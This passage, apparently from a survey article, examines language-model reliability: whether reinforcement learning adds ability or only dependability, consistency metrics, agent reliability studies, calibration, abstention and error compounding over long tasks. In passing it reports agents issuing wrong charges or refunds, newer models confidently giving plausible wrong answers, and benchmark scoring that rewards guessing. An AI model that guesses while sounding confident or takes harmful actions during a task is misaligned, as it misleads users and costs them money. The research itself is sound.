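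Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, found much the same in newer models, using 120 AIME problems:

| Model | pass@1 | pass@16 | pass@64 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, base | 10.3% | 31.0% | 43.3% | 61.6% |
| Qwen3-4B, trained | 19.8% | 39.4% | 51.9% | 61.4% |
| Qwen3-8B, base | 19.8% | 38.6% | 50.2% | 68.3% |
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 28.3% | 50.1% | 57.4% | 66.8% |

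Another kind of post-training can add ability. Yue and colleagues also tested a 7B model fine-tuned on solutions written by the much stronger DeepSeek-R1, a method called distillation. It beat its base model at every k, but the new ability came from the stronger model.

### Lucky guesses

The main objection to these comparisons is that success at very large k can come from guessing. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so random guessing has a 23% chance of producing the right one at least once in 256 attempts and a 64% chance in 1,024. Guessing probably helps base models more than trained ones, because base models' answers vary more. In Zhang and colleagues' main experiment, 16 attempts at a problem produced on average 9.4 different final answers from the base model and 8.0 from the trained one.

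*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) proposes CoT-Pass@K, a stricter measure that assesses whether both the reasoning and the final answer are correct. The paper argues that reinforcement learning promotes correct reasoning, and that measuring only final answers can miss this.

Yue and colleagues had anticipated the objection. They read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems, which a model solved less than 5% of the time. On GSM8K, the base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. On AIME, they first removed problems that a model could guess without reasoning. The base model then had a sound solution for five of six, leaving out one unclear case, and the trained model for four of six. They found the same crossover in programming, where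 a program can hardly pass a full set of tests by luck. Guessing therefore can't explain the whole result, but it makes small differences at k = 256 on AIME hard to interpret.

### Longer training and harder tasks

Another reply is that the training was too short or the tasks too easy. *ProRL*, a 2025 paper by Liu, Diao and colleagues, makes the best-known case for longer training. As described in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe, 2026), *ProRL* argues that prolonged reinforcement learning can enable a model to solve problems that the base model failed even with extensive sampling. Yue and colleagues got the opposite result from a longer run, but that run kept reusing the same 2,000 problems. *CoScale-RL* (2026) still describes extending what a model can solve as difficult without a large set of worked examples.

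In reinforcement learning, a model learns nothing from a problem if all its attempts fail. To address this, Cai and colleagues drew 256 answers per problem to find those that a model rarely or never solved, then fine-tuned it on a teacher's solutions to about 20 of them before continuing with reinforcement learning. They did this three times, with five models of 7 or 8 billion parameters. Average pass@256 rose by 9.8 points over the starting models, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5 points. Because the method relied on some distillation, though only a small amount, the result doesn't show that reinforcement learning alone can get past the limit.

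Abdulsalam and colleagues trained a small model from scratch, without a teacher, on an invented game of rewriting strings of letters, where one rule might turn "ae" into "c" and another "bc" into "a". In pretraining, the model saw only single steps. It then had to reduce long strings to one target letter within 256 tokens, and was rewarded only for ending on the right letter. The harder problems took too many single steps to fit within that limit, so the model had to find shortcuts, such as going straight from "bae" to "a". On the two hardest levels, the starting model solved no problems in 1,024 attempts, while the trained model solved some within 16 attempts.

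The researchers could check every step against the rules, so lucky guesses can't be the explanation. They also tried fine-tuning the model only on its own successful answers. The model copied any invalid steps in those answers and kept using many false shortcuts. Reinforcement learning also made steps common in failed answers less likely, and most of the shortcuts that survived were valid.

The result also held for Qwen3-4B, which the researchers first taught to simplify logic circuits one step at a time. At the four levels where step-by-step solutions were too long to fit, the trained model solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 of the 40 problems per level within 16 attempts. The starting model rarely solved any of them in 1,024 attempts. Every success used a valid shortcut. On seven of nine circuits, the trained model correctly applied a shortcut it had never needed in training.

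However, the token limit made these problems hard. The starting model solved 39 of the 40 circuits whose step-by-step solutions fit within the limit, so it might have solved many of the others with a higher one. The training taught the model a shorter method for a kind of problem it could already solve. The success of this training also depended on pretraining. In the letter game, models whose pretraining data rarely showed several reductions in a row never learned to use shortcuts reliably.

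Agents that use tools may have more scope to combine steps in new ways. In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) trained a 7B model to answer questions in which the second search depends on the result of the first, such as the nationality of a given film's director. With 64 attempts at each question, the trained agent solved 81 of 100 and the base model solved 77. The trained agent solved five questions that the base model missed, and the reverse happened once. A split at least that uneven would occur about 22% of the time if training made no difference, so this is weak evidence of new ability. On a single attempt, the trained agent did slightly worse, solving 33.5% compared with the base model's 36.3%.

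Two other positive results use fairly small k. *KARL* (2026) reports that a search agent did better with two attempts than its base model did with 16. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) applied reinforcement learning directly to a model partway through pretraining and raised both pass@1 and pass@32 on GSM8K. Applying it after supervised fine-tuning only sharpened what the model already did. But training can produce such gains by making a model more dependable, without adding any new ability. If training raises the chance of solving a problem from 5% to 60%, the trained model has an 84% chance of solving it in two attempts, while the base model has only a 56% chance in 16.

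As of late 2026, ordinary reinforcement learning on competition mathematics still mostly makes existing abilities dependable. The best evidence that reinforcement learning can add new abilities comes from small models rewarded for combining steps they can already perform to solve artificial problems. None of these studies covers the much larger training runs behind frontier models.

### Sharpening a model without training it

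If reinforcement learning only makes a model favour its own most probable answers, a better sampling method should do the same without training. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, tested this by raising the probability of each whole answer to the fourth power and rescaling, which makes likely answers much likelier.

This differs from lowering the temperature, which makes likely tokens more likely one token at a time. Suppose a model can write three answers, with probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, and the last two begin with the same word. That word has a combined probability of 0.6, so a low temperature makes it even more likely. Raising each token's probability to the fourth power leaves the most likely answer with a 16% chance. Raising the probabilities of whole answers to the fourth power gives it 61%, because each of the other answers is less likely on its own.

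Nobody can list every possible answer, so Karan and Du's sampler approximates the result. It writes a block of 192 tokens, picks a random point in the text, and rewrites everything after it. It then keeps one of the two versions, chosen mainly by how probable each is under the model. It does this ten times before moving on to the next block. On MATH500, a set of competition math problems, the method uses almost nine times as many tokens as normal sampling.

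The sampler raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on MATH500 from 49.6% to 74.8%, compared with 78.5% after GRPO. Using a low temperature alone gave 69.0%, so most of the gain did not depend on the new sampler. On HumanEval, a programming test, the sampler scored 57.3% and GRPO 53.7%, though GRPO had trained only on mathematics. *Power-SMC* (2026) describes a version of the sampler that is 7 to 40 times faster and about as accurate.

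Sharpening has so far failed to match reinforcement learning on harder problems. Zhang and colleagues tried Karan and Du's sampler on three base models, and on MATH500 it recovered only 18–27% of the gain from training. The figure is small partly because their baseline already used a fairly low temperature. On AIME the sampler did not consistently help, and for Qwen3-4B the share of responses without a final answer rose from 12% to 22%. The sampler might do better with more computation or a higher length limit.

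To find what the training had changed, Zhang and colleagues then let the 4B base model write its own answers, but wherever its most probable next token differed from the trained model's, they used the trained model's token. This replaced about 4% of tokens and recovered 90.5% of the gain in pass@1. Using the base model's own most probable token at those points instead recovered only about half. Most of the trained model's advantage therefore came from a small number of different token choices, and making the base model more consistent was not enough to reproduce it.

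Some of those choices look trivial. The trained model usually began with "Alright", and making the base model start with that word recovered 35% of the gain. The trained model also often wrote "Wait" before checking its work, but writing it seems to help only when there is something to check. Forcing the base model to write "Wait" at fixed kinds of places cut its accuracy from 10% to 4.5%.

The mixture of the two models also solved 67.5% of the problems at least once in 256 attempts, compared with 61.4% for the trained model alone. A model can therefore gain most of the dependability without losing so much variety. The mixture is a research tool because it requires running both models for every token.

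### Choosing an answer and testing it

A base model's high pass@k at large k is useful only to someone who can tell which answers are right. With a perfect checker, the success rate from choosing the best of N answers equals pass@N. Without one, people often take the most common answer. In Zhang and colleagues' main experiment, at least one of 16 answers from the 4B base model was right on 30% of the AIME problems, but the most common answer was right on only 17%. A single answer from the trained model was right 19% of the time, more often than the base model's most common answer out of 16.

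Even a perfect checker can't choose an answer that the model never writes. *Interaction Scaling* (Li and Shi, 2026) used 15 hard programming tasks to compare this kind of selection, using Claude Sonnet 4, with longer thinking and with two ways of revising a program after seeing test results. In one, a single agent wrote and revised the program. In the other, a second copy of the model turned the test results into a list of faults.

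| Tokens per task | Longer thinking | Best of many, perfect checker | Revision by one agent | Revision with a reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 60.0% | 80.0% | 57.8% | 62.2% |
| 5,000 | 73.3% | 77.8% | 93.3% | 91.1% |
| 20,000 | 73.3% | 86.7% | 97.8% | 100% |

Selection did best on the smallest budget but then levelled off at 86.7%, while revision kept improving. Li and Shi attribute the difference to where the information comes from. More thinking and more samples draw on the same parameters and prompt, whereas running a program can reveal something that is in neither, such as an input that makes the program fail.

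The gap at the largest budget is only two tasks, since 86.7% is 13 out of 15. The comparison also favours revision, because the revising model received the input that had failed and the output the test expected, while the perfect checker only picked out programs that passed. The same tests set the final score, so some of the improvement may have come from learning details of the specification that the original prompt left unclear.

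The kind of feedback also matters. In a smaller comparison with one review per attempt, the model solved 13 of 15 tasks by rereading its own work, and a tool that checks the form of code without running it did not improve on that. With test results as feedback, the model solved 14 and used about 2.5 times fewer tokens. With the full method, GPT-5 also reached 100% on the 15 tasks, and Qwen3-235B reached 93.3%.

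Post-training can make a model's attempts too similar, which reduces the benefit of choosing among them. Li and Shi fine-tuned an 8B model on successful work by a larger one, then trained a second version that also used the small model's own approved outputs. The second version behaved more consistently from turn to turn, but with three attempts it solved 7 of 18 tasks, compared with 10 for the first.

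### Model size and post-training

Zhang and colleagues' AIME results allow a rough comparison between training scale and post-training. Reinforcement learning raised the 4B model's pass@1 from 10.3% to 19.8%, the same score as the 8B base model. At k = 256, however, the 8B base model solved 68.3% of the problems, while the trained 4B model solved 61.4%. The 8B base model was more dependable than the 4B base model and could solve more problems, whereas reinforcement learning improved only dependability. This comparison covers one pair of models from one family, tested on 120 problems.

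Ability and dependability are harder to separate in agents. Roig (2025), in *How Do LLMs Fail In Agentic Scenarios?*, read the records of 900 runs in which three models handled files, spreadsheets and databases. On some tasks that involved uncertainty, Llama 4 Maverick, with 400 billion parameters, barely beat Granite 4 Small, with 32 billion. DeepSeek V3.1 did best by a wide margin. It scored 92.2% on the full benchmark from which the runs were taken, compared with 58.5% for Granite.

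Roig attributes DeepSeek V3.1's lead to reinforcement learning in post-training rather than to its size, although at 671 billion parameters it is the largest of the three models. The earlier DeepSeek V3 has the same architecture and size but scored lower. Comparing these two releases is better than comparing models from different companies, but the releases may also differ in other parts of their training.

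Three models are too few to establish how size affects agents in general. Total parameter count also exaggerates the difference between Maverick and Granite, because Maverick uses only 17 billion of its parameters for each token. Roig ran all three models with thinking turned off, though many people would now turn it on for such tasks. Still, many of the failures involved habits that post-training could plausibly change, such as guessing how a database was organised instead of checking.

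## Consistency, robustness and warning of failure

Two models can have the same average accuracy and still differ widely in how far a user can depend on them. Suppose model A has a 90% chance of success on every task, while model B always solves 90% of tasks and never solves the rest. Repeated attempts separate them:

| Measure | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on one attempt | 90% | 90% |
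| pass@4 (at least one of four succeeds) | 99.99% | 90% |
| pass^4 (all four succeed) | 65.6% | 90% |
| pass^16 (all sixteen succeed) | 18.5% | 90% |

Model A can do more tasks than model B, but it may fail at any of them on any day. Someone who uses model B for a while can learn which tasks not to give it.

The formula pass^k = p^k holds for a single task with success rate p. For a set of tasks, an evaluator has to work out p^k for each task and then take the average. If the average accuracy is a, the result can lie anywhere in the range

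a^k ≤ pass^k ≤ a.

For a given average accuracy a, pass^k is lowest when every task has the same success rate, as for model A, and highest when each task either always succeeds or always fails, as for model B. For two attempts, pass^2 is exactly a² + v, where v is the variance of the success rates between tasks, which an accuracy score leaves out. This gives 0.81 + 0 = 0.81 for model A and 0.81 + 0.09 = 0.90 for model B.

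Evaluators can't observe p directly, so they run each task several times. If c of n attempts succeed, the usual estimate of pass^k is the share of all sets of k attempts, chosen from the n, that contain only successes. With five successes in six attempts, 5 of the 15 sets of four contain only successes, so the estimate of pass^4 is 33%. Raising the observed success rate of 5/6 to the fourth power gives 48%, but this method overestimates pass^4 on average.

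### Humanity's First Exam

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measures consistency on questions that most people find easy. Its 544 prompts form 136 families, each with a seed question and three variations that change the wording, objects or layout but keep the same logic. In one family, the model sees a picture of a neon sign and must list the colour of the third letter of each word. A model passes a family only if it answers each of the four prompts correctly four times. According to *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026), the researchers ran each prompt six times, without web search or code.

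The top five of the 18 models answered 96–98% of prompts correctly on a single attempt. If their errors had fallen at random, all 16 answers in a family would have been right 52–72% of the time. These models passed 85.8% of families on average, so their errors must be concentrated in some of the families.

The results for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, the best of the 18 models, show how concentrated the errors are. Its accuracy was 97.8%. If its errors were random, it would have passed 70% of families, but it passed 92.4%. All its errors therefore fell in 7.6% of the sets of 16 answers, with an average of between four and five per failed set. Random errors would have averaged just over one. A model that always failed the same 12 prompts, each in a different family, would produce nearly the same figures (97.8% accuracy and 91.2% of families passed). Astra's remaining failures thus look more like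 weaknesses on a few particular prompts than like occasional random errors. Each of the top five models solved every family at least once.

The exam covers companies' most capable models as well as their faster and cheaper ones. The 12 representative models each solved between 98.5% and 100% of families at least once, but the share they solved every time ranged from 18.6% to 92.4%. A buyer who saw only the first measure would have almost no reason to pay for a better model. Rankings on the second measure did not always follow product tiers. Gemini 4 Carbon, which Faisal calls Google's flagship, solved 80.5% of families every time and ranked behind Gemini 4 Neon. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 solved 73.7% every time.

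Visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers. Misjudged positions, directions or paths made up 31% and miscounted objects 23%. More thinking helped much less on visual questions than on text and symbols. One possible reason is that models think mostly in words, which can't restore a detail they missed in the picture. The Decoder's *Even the best AI models fail at visual tasks toddlers handle easily* describes a case in which Gemini 3 Pro reasoned in words about the geometry of a puzzle but overlooked the exact outline of the missing piece. The puzzle came from BabyVision, a set of 388 visual tasks on which Gemini 3 Pro scored 49.7% and adults 94.1%. On counting blocks in three dimensions, the best model scored 20.5% and people 100%. A score that low suggests that the model lacks the capability, so repeating or rewording the question wouldn't help.

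Kelly's team accepted a seed question only if at least one of five models from the first half of 2026 got it wrong at least once in four attempts. Even a question that each model answered correctly 97% of the time would have a 46% chance of passing this filter, because there were 20 attempts in total. The filter still makes the exam overstate how often models fail on ordinary easy questions. It also favours models other than these five, because some of their failures were bad luck that another model would not repeat. This effect could explain part of the "significant progress" over six months that Google's *We're launching Humanity's First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* reports.

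A seed question stayed in the exam only if at least three of four human raters answered it correctly. The raters' average accuracy on a single attempt was 90.8%, below that of the top five models. Showing that people are more reliable than models on these questions would require having people answer whole families of questions repeatedly.

### Four aspects of an agent's reliability

Agents can be unreliable in more ways than a model that answers a single question. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues took four aspects from industries such as aviation and nuclear power and turned them into scores between 0 and 1:

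- Consistency: whether repeated runs of a task have the same outcome, follow similar steps and use similar amounts of time and money.
- Robustness: accuracy under changed conditions divided by normal accuracy, with a maximum of 1. An agent that drops from 60% to 48% scores 0.8.
- Predictability: whether the agent's stated confidence matches its results.
- Safety: 1 minus the chance of breaking a rule multiplied by the average severity of the breach.

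They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks. One was 165 questions from GAIA, the test Starace used to compare harnesses. The other was τ-bench, in which an agent handles requests from simulated airline customers and can issue refunds or change bookings. They used only the 26 of its 50 tasks that an earlier check had found free of errors, so each task accounts for almost four percentage points of the score.

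Each agent attempted every task five times. The researchers set the temperature to zero wherever they could, which keeps random variation low. Many users will therefore see more variation than the researchers did. They also had GPT-4o write five paraphrases of each task, made tools fail at random, and changed the format of data, for instance by renaming "flight_number" to "flightNumber" or writing 14:00 as 2:00 PM.

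Overall reliability improved only slightly over 24 months of releases, while accuracy rose steadily. Reliability gains were moderate on τ-bench and barely visible on GAIA. The overall score gives equal weight to consistency, robustness and predictability, and only a ninth of it measures whether repeated runs of a task agree on success or failure. Another two ninths measure robustness to tool failures and to format changes, where most models were already near the maximum and had little room to improve. The way the researchers built the score therefore partly explains the flat trend. They deliberately left safety out because an average can hide a rare disaster.

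### Rewording

Agents handled failing tools well but paraphrases badly. Rabanser and colleagues find this surprising, because a failed tool is a real obstacle, while a paraphrase has essentially the same meaning as the original.

The tool failures may have been too mild. The researchers introduced a fault into 20% of calls, but in their published pseudocode the surrounding software retries each failed call up to three times, with a 30%, 50% and then 70% chance of recovery. Only about a tenth of the faults persist through all three retries, so the agent has to deal with a failure in roughly 2% of calls. At the much higher failure rates in *Claw-Eval*, agents did become less consistent.

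The effect of paraphrasing a request depended on the task. On τ-bench, most of the leading models lost little accuracy when a customer asked for the same flight in chattier language, but on GAIA, several models' accuracy dropped considerably. Rabanser's team suggest that a customer-service agent has only a few valid actions to choose from, so it usually picks the same one even if it slightly misreads the request. An agent searching the open web may take a different approach after a misreading and build on its mistake.

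Rewording also matters for questions that need no tools. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) reworded questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic and professional subjects. The accuracy of six models fell by 7.0 points on average, and by 19.8 points in both law and ethics. The paper attributes this to familiarity with the test, since it found signs that 13.8% of the questions had leaked into training data. Leakage is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the paper ranks it as worst in science and mathematics and mildest in the humanities, which would normally include ethics, where accuracy fell far more than average.

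A model's accuracy can fall when questions are paraphrased, either because it had memorised the original wording or because it knows the material but the new wording throws it off. In the first case the original score overstates its capability, and in the second the lower score understates it. The fall in accuracy looks the same either way. Humanity's First Exam reduces the problem of memorisation by using newly written questions, most of which Google keeps private.

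### Whether consistency is independent of accuracy

Rabanser and colleagues describe all four aspects as independent of raw capability. Their formula for outcome consistency allows a check. For a task with success rate p, the score is

C = (2p − 1)²,

and they average it over all tasks. A task that succeeds in all five runs scores 1, and so does a task that fails in all five. Four successes give 0.36 and three give 0.04.

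The formula has a simpler meaning. The chance that two runs of a task disagree is 2p(1 − p), and C equals 1 minus twice that chance. Averaged over tasks, it can also be written as

C = (2a − 1)² + 4v = 1 − 4(a − pass^2),

with a for average accuracy and v for the variance between tasks, as before. Model A from the start of this section scores 0.64 and model B scores 1, although both are right 90% of the time.

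So consistency is free to vary when accuracy is middling, and much less so near the extremes. With an accuracy of 50%, C can be anything from 0 to 1. With 90% it can't be below 0.64, and with 98% it can't be below 0.92. The same limits apply in reverse to bad models, so an agent with 2% accuracy must also score at least 0.92. (Estimates from five runs are a little higher still, because a task that succeeds half the time will often go four to one or five to nil by chance.)

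This affects the study's most striking result about size, that smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Imagine a small model that always solves half of the tasks and always fails the other half. A larger model always solves the same half and solves each of the others 50% of the time. The larger model is more accurate, 75% against 50%, and its pass^5 is slightly higher, 51.6% against 50%. Yet its consistency is 0.5, while the small model's is a perfect 1. The larger model is therefore no worse for a user who needs right answers, but it is worse for one who needs to know beforehand which tasks will fail.

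Rabanser's team suggest instead that larger models vary more from run to run because they can approach a task in more ways, but they did not test this. They do acknowledge the effect of low accuracy when explaining why some models were more consistent on GAIA's harder questions than on its easier ones. To separate the two explanations, someone would have to compare small and large models on tasks where both have the same success rate.

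Agents also varied in how they worked, regardless of whether they succeeded. From run to run they tended to use the same kinds of action in a different order, and on GAIA the amount of computation they used for the same task varied considerably. This matters to a company that has to budget for an agent or audit its steps, but for most users, reaching the right answer in a different way isn't a failure.

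### Larger, newer and thinking models

"Larger" here means a higher tier in a company's range, since the models' sizes are not public. The measures moved in different directions:

| Measure | Larger models | Newer models |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome consistency | Often equal or lower | Little improvement |
| Robustness | Generally better | Modest gains on paraphrases, others already near the maximum |
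| Calibration | Generally better | Clearly better |
| Discrimination | No trend reported | Better on τ-bench, flat or worse on GAIA |
| Safety | Generally better | Fewer violations |

On average, larger models were more reliable. So were models that think before answering, although their reliability rose less than their accuracy. Thinking made no significant difference to predictability on GAIA or to consistency on τ-bench. Among the safety violations flagged by a GPT-4o judge, wrong charges or refunds were the most common.

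Princeton University's *Key Findings* concludes from these results that scaling alone will not solve the reliability problem. The table gives little support for that conclusion on calibration, safety and robustness to paraphrases, which all improved with model size. The conclusion rests mainly on outcome consistency, where part of the trend may come from the formula.

Reliability needs separate study until accuracy reaches 100%, because two models with the same score can fail in very different ways. One may fail only on a fixed set of tasks, which engineers can identify and exclude, while the other may fail on any task. Rabanser and colleagues accept that a perfect model would make this unnecessary, since it would always be consistent, and well calibrated if it reported full confidence. But they point out that current models are far from perfect on realistic tasks, and that researchers keep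 making harder benchmarks as models improve.

The reply is sound for the tasks in their study. For easier tasks, the sceptic is right only about two runs, not about many. At 99% accuracy, C is at least 0.96 whatever the pattern of errors, but the chance of 100 successes in a row can range from 37% if the errors are spread out to 99% if they are concentrated. That difference matters to a business that runs the same request thousands of times a day.

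### Why the two studies seem to disagree

Humanity's First Exam suggests that better models are far more reliable, while the agent study found little progress. The measures explain much of this. Family pass^4 rewards only correct answers, so it can't fall when a model gets better at a task. Outcome consistency also rewards dependable failure, so it falls as a model moves from hopeless to mediocre. If a model has the same success rate on every task, the two measures behave like this:

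| Success rate | pass^4 | Outcome consistency |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.01% | 0.64 |
| 50% | 6.3% | 0 |
| 90% | 65.6% | 0.64 |
| 98% | 92.2% | 0.92 |

The models tested on the exam mostly fell at the lower end of this table's last step, where both measures rise together. Agents could much more easily be right some of the time on GAIA's harder questions.

The tasks also differ, since the exam consists of single questions without tools, whereas an agent may take dozens of steps and can go wrong at any of them. The exam includes newer models, such as GPT-6.2 and Gemini 4, while the agent study ends with GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. These two studies therefore don't show how much of the improvement on the exam the newest models would carry over to agent work. Running those models through the same 26 customer-service tasks, and reporting pass^5 alongside consistency, would do much to answer that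 question.

### Random and systematic errors

A model can fail at a task because it settles on the same wrong answer each time or because its answers scatter. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, separated the two with a standard decomposition from statistics:

error = bias² + variance.

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the right one, and variance is how much individual answers differ from that average. "Error-incoherence" is the share of the error that comes from variance. The wider concern is whether advanced AI would fail by steadily pursuing a wrong goal or by behaving erratically and causing something like an industrial accident.

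For a pass-or-fail result with success rate p, the squared bias is (1 − p)² and the variance is p(1 − p). They add up to 1 − p, the failure rate, so the random share of the error is p. Nine-tenths of model A's error is therefore random, and none of model B's is. For software repairs, Hägele's team applied this kind of squared error to each unit test. For multiple-choice questions, they used a related measure based on probabilities.

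Hägele and colleagues ran Qwen3 models of up to 32 billion parameters on MMLU, with at least 30 samples per question. They grouped the questions by difficulty, measured by how long the largest model reasoned about them. Accuracy improved with size in every group, and fastest on the hardest questions. The random share of the error fell as models grew on easy questions, but stayed level or rose on the hardest ones, though they call this trend noisy. They also trained small models from scratch to imitate a procedure that searches step by step for the lowest point of a mathematical function. As these models grew, their systematic error (bias) shrank much faster than their random error (variance), though both fell.

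The random share of a model's error can rise without the model becoming less dependable. When a model goes from solving a hard task 10% of the time to 50%, the random share of its error also goes from 10% to 50%, because it fails less consistently. The results do show that increasing model size reduced systematic errors on hard questions faster than random ones. That fits the agent study, in which larger models were more accurate but not more consistent. The results on easy questions fit Humanity's First Exam, where the best models' few remaining errors kept recurring in the same places.

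The random share also rose with the length of the model's thinking. Even among answers to the same question, the half with longer thinking had a higher random share than the half with shorter thinking, though accuracy was similar. But giving models a larger thinking budget slightly reduced the random share for every model except Claude Sonnet 4. Long thinking on a particular attempt may be a symptom of confusion, in which case a user could treat it as a warning sign.

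Combining repeated attempts is a simple way to reduce random errors, but it doesn't reduce systematic ones. Hägele's team averaged the answer probabilities from up to 32 attempts by o4-mini, an OpenAI model, at difficult science questions. The variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of attempts, but the bias didn't change. Voting has a similar limitation. If a model answers a yes-or-no question correctly 70% of the time, the majority of five independent attempts will be right 84% of the time. If it is right only 30% of the time, the majority will be right 16% of the time, so voting makes a systematic error worse. Voting also can't help after an agent has taken an action it can't undo, such as sending an email or issuing a refund.

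### Confidence as a warning

An unreliable model is easier to use if it signals which of its answers to distrust. Calibration and discrimination measure different parts of that ability, and an agent can have one without the other. For example, an agent that succeeds on 70% of tasks and always reports 70% confidence is calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help users tell its successes from its failures. If it instead reported 95% whenever it succeeded and 30% whenever it failed, it would discriminate perfectly but be miscalibrated, because it would always succeed at 95% confidence and never at 30%.

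| Score | Always 70% | 95% or 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration | 1.00 | 0.875 |
| Discrimination | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Brier score | 0.79 | 0.97 |

The first agent is perfectly calibrated because it reports 70% confidence and succeeds 70% of the time, but its confidence doesn't help identify which results to check. The second reports slightly too little confidence when it succeeds and too much when it fails, but checking every result below 50% will catch all of its mistakes. Calibration here is 1 minus the average gap between confidence and success rate. Discrimination is the AUROC, the chance that a success gets a higher confidence than a failure. The Brier score, here 1 minus the average squared distance between confidence and outcome, depends on both.

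Rabanser and colleagues use only the Brier score to measure predictability in their overall figure, but that score also rises with accuracy. An agent that is right 98% of the time and always reports 98% confidence gets 0.98, even though its reports give no warning of which answers are wrong.

The researchers asked each agent to rate its confidence from 0 to 100 after it had finished. Newer models were better calibrated, the Claude models most of all, and Claude Opus 4.7 was underconfident on GAIA. On τ-bench, every agent was badly overconfident. Discrimination, or how well confidence separates successes from failures, had improved there, but from a very low level. When the researchers kept only the results in which an agent was most confident, most models were no more accurate than in a random selection, and only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 did modestly better. On GAIA, most models' confidence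 was somewhat useful for selecting correct results, but the newest models did no better than older ones on this measure, and a few did worse.

A rating at the end also comes too late for the tasks on which a warning matters most. An airline agent that reports 40% confidence after refunding the wrong amount has already sent the money. The work on probes suggests that the agent's stated confidence may leave out some of the information in its internal state. Rabanser's team chose self-ratings because people who use commercial models through an ordinary interface have no access to anything better.

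### Declining to answer

A model that could tell its likely failures apart could also decline those questions. Say that a right answer is worth 1 point, a wrong one costs c points and declining scores 0. A model with probability p of being right should then answer only if

p > c / (1 + c).

If a mistake does as much harm as a right answer does good, the confidence threshold for answering is 50%. If the harm is nine times the good, the threshold is 90%. Good calibration puts the threshold in the right place, and good discrimination keeps the model from declining questions it would have answered correctly. Most benchmarks count only right answers, which sets c to zero, so a model scores best by always answering, even when it is guessing.

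Early evidence suggested that progress was making this worse. *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, *Nature*, 2024) compared older and newer members of several model families. The smaller and earlier models often avoided questions they could not answer. The larger ones, with more post-training, gave more right answers, but also gave plausible wrong answers where the earlier models had avoided the question. The study compared the models' errors with how difficult people found each question. According to *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026), 189 residents of the United States and Britain took part in the human test, which ranged from simple sums to advanced science. Size and post-training changed together in many of these models, so the result is weak evidence against size in particular.

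The models in that study are now several generations old, and some of the trend has since reversed. Calibration has improved, and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon made about half as many unsupported claims in internal tests as its predecessor, Argon. According to Help Net Security's *Google says Gemini 4 Carbon beats its predecessors* (2026), Carbon also points out missing information and explains its limitations before it acts on unclear instructions. Google also reports 29% less "under-service". If that means doing less than the user asked for, Carbon became more cautious without refusing more work.

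Evaluators have started to penalise wrong answers. Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026) describes AA-Omniscience, a test of knowledge and hallucination scored from −100 to +100. Carbon had the best score, 54. This score alone doesn't show how often a model declined to answer. If right answers count +1, wrong ones −1 and declined ones 0, a model could score 54 by getting 77% right and 23% wrong, or by getting 54% right and declining the rest. A hospital would probably prefer the second model and a quiz team the first, so a useful report would give the percentages of right, wrong and declined answers separately.

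## Long tasks and long conversations

A success rate that is good enough for one question can be far too low for a task with hundreds of steps, because one mistake may spoil everything after it. Larger models and more thinking have greatly increased the length of the tasks that models complete half the time. The tasks they complete 99% of the time are much shorter, and nobody has measured their length well. In long conversations, models also tend to build on their own earlier mistakes.

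### How errors compound

Suppose a model gets each step of a task right with probability p, whatever happened before, and a single wrong step ruins the task. The chance of completing n steps is then pⁿ. The longest task the model completes at success rate s is the one for which pⁿ = s. Taking logarithms of both sides gives

n = ln s / ln p.

With 99% accuracy per step, the chance of getting every step right falls to 50% after 69 steps (0.693 / 0.01005). With 99.9% accuracy, it falls to 50% after 693 steps.

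| Accuracy per step | Steps at 50% success | Steps at 80% success | Steps at 99% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 7 | 2 | 0 |
| 99% | 69 | 22 | 1 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 223 | 10 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 2,231 | 100 |

When errors are rare, halving the error rate doubles the length of task a model can complete at a given success rate. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, use this to argue that short tests understate the value of scaling. Raising per-step accuracy from 99% to 99.9% adds less than a point to the score on a test of single steps, but it makes the feasible task ten times longer. But as the last column shows, a model that gets 99.9% of steps right can chain only ten of them if the whole task has to succeed 99% of the time.

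The formula leaves out repairs. An agent that catches and fixes nine out of ten of its errors can complete tasks as long as one that makes a tenth as many and fixes none, so a test suite that exposes mistakes helps a great deal. The formula also assumes that accuracy stays the same throughout a task, but Sinha and colleagues found that it often doesn't.

### Carrying out a known plan

A model can fail a long task because it lacks knowledge, plans badly, or makes mistakes while carrying out a good plan. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) suggests that agents struggle more with stringing actions together than with single steps. To test execution alone, Sinha's team gave models the knowledge and the plan.

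The prompt contained a dictionary that mapped five-letter words to whole numbers between −99 and 99. In each turn the model received one word and had to look up its number and add it to a running total. If "apple" is 12 and "chair" is −30, the right answers are 12 after the first turn and −18 after the second. The task didn't require the model to recall anything from training or make any decisions.

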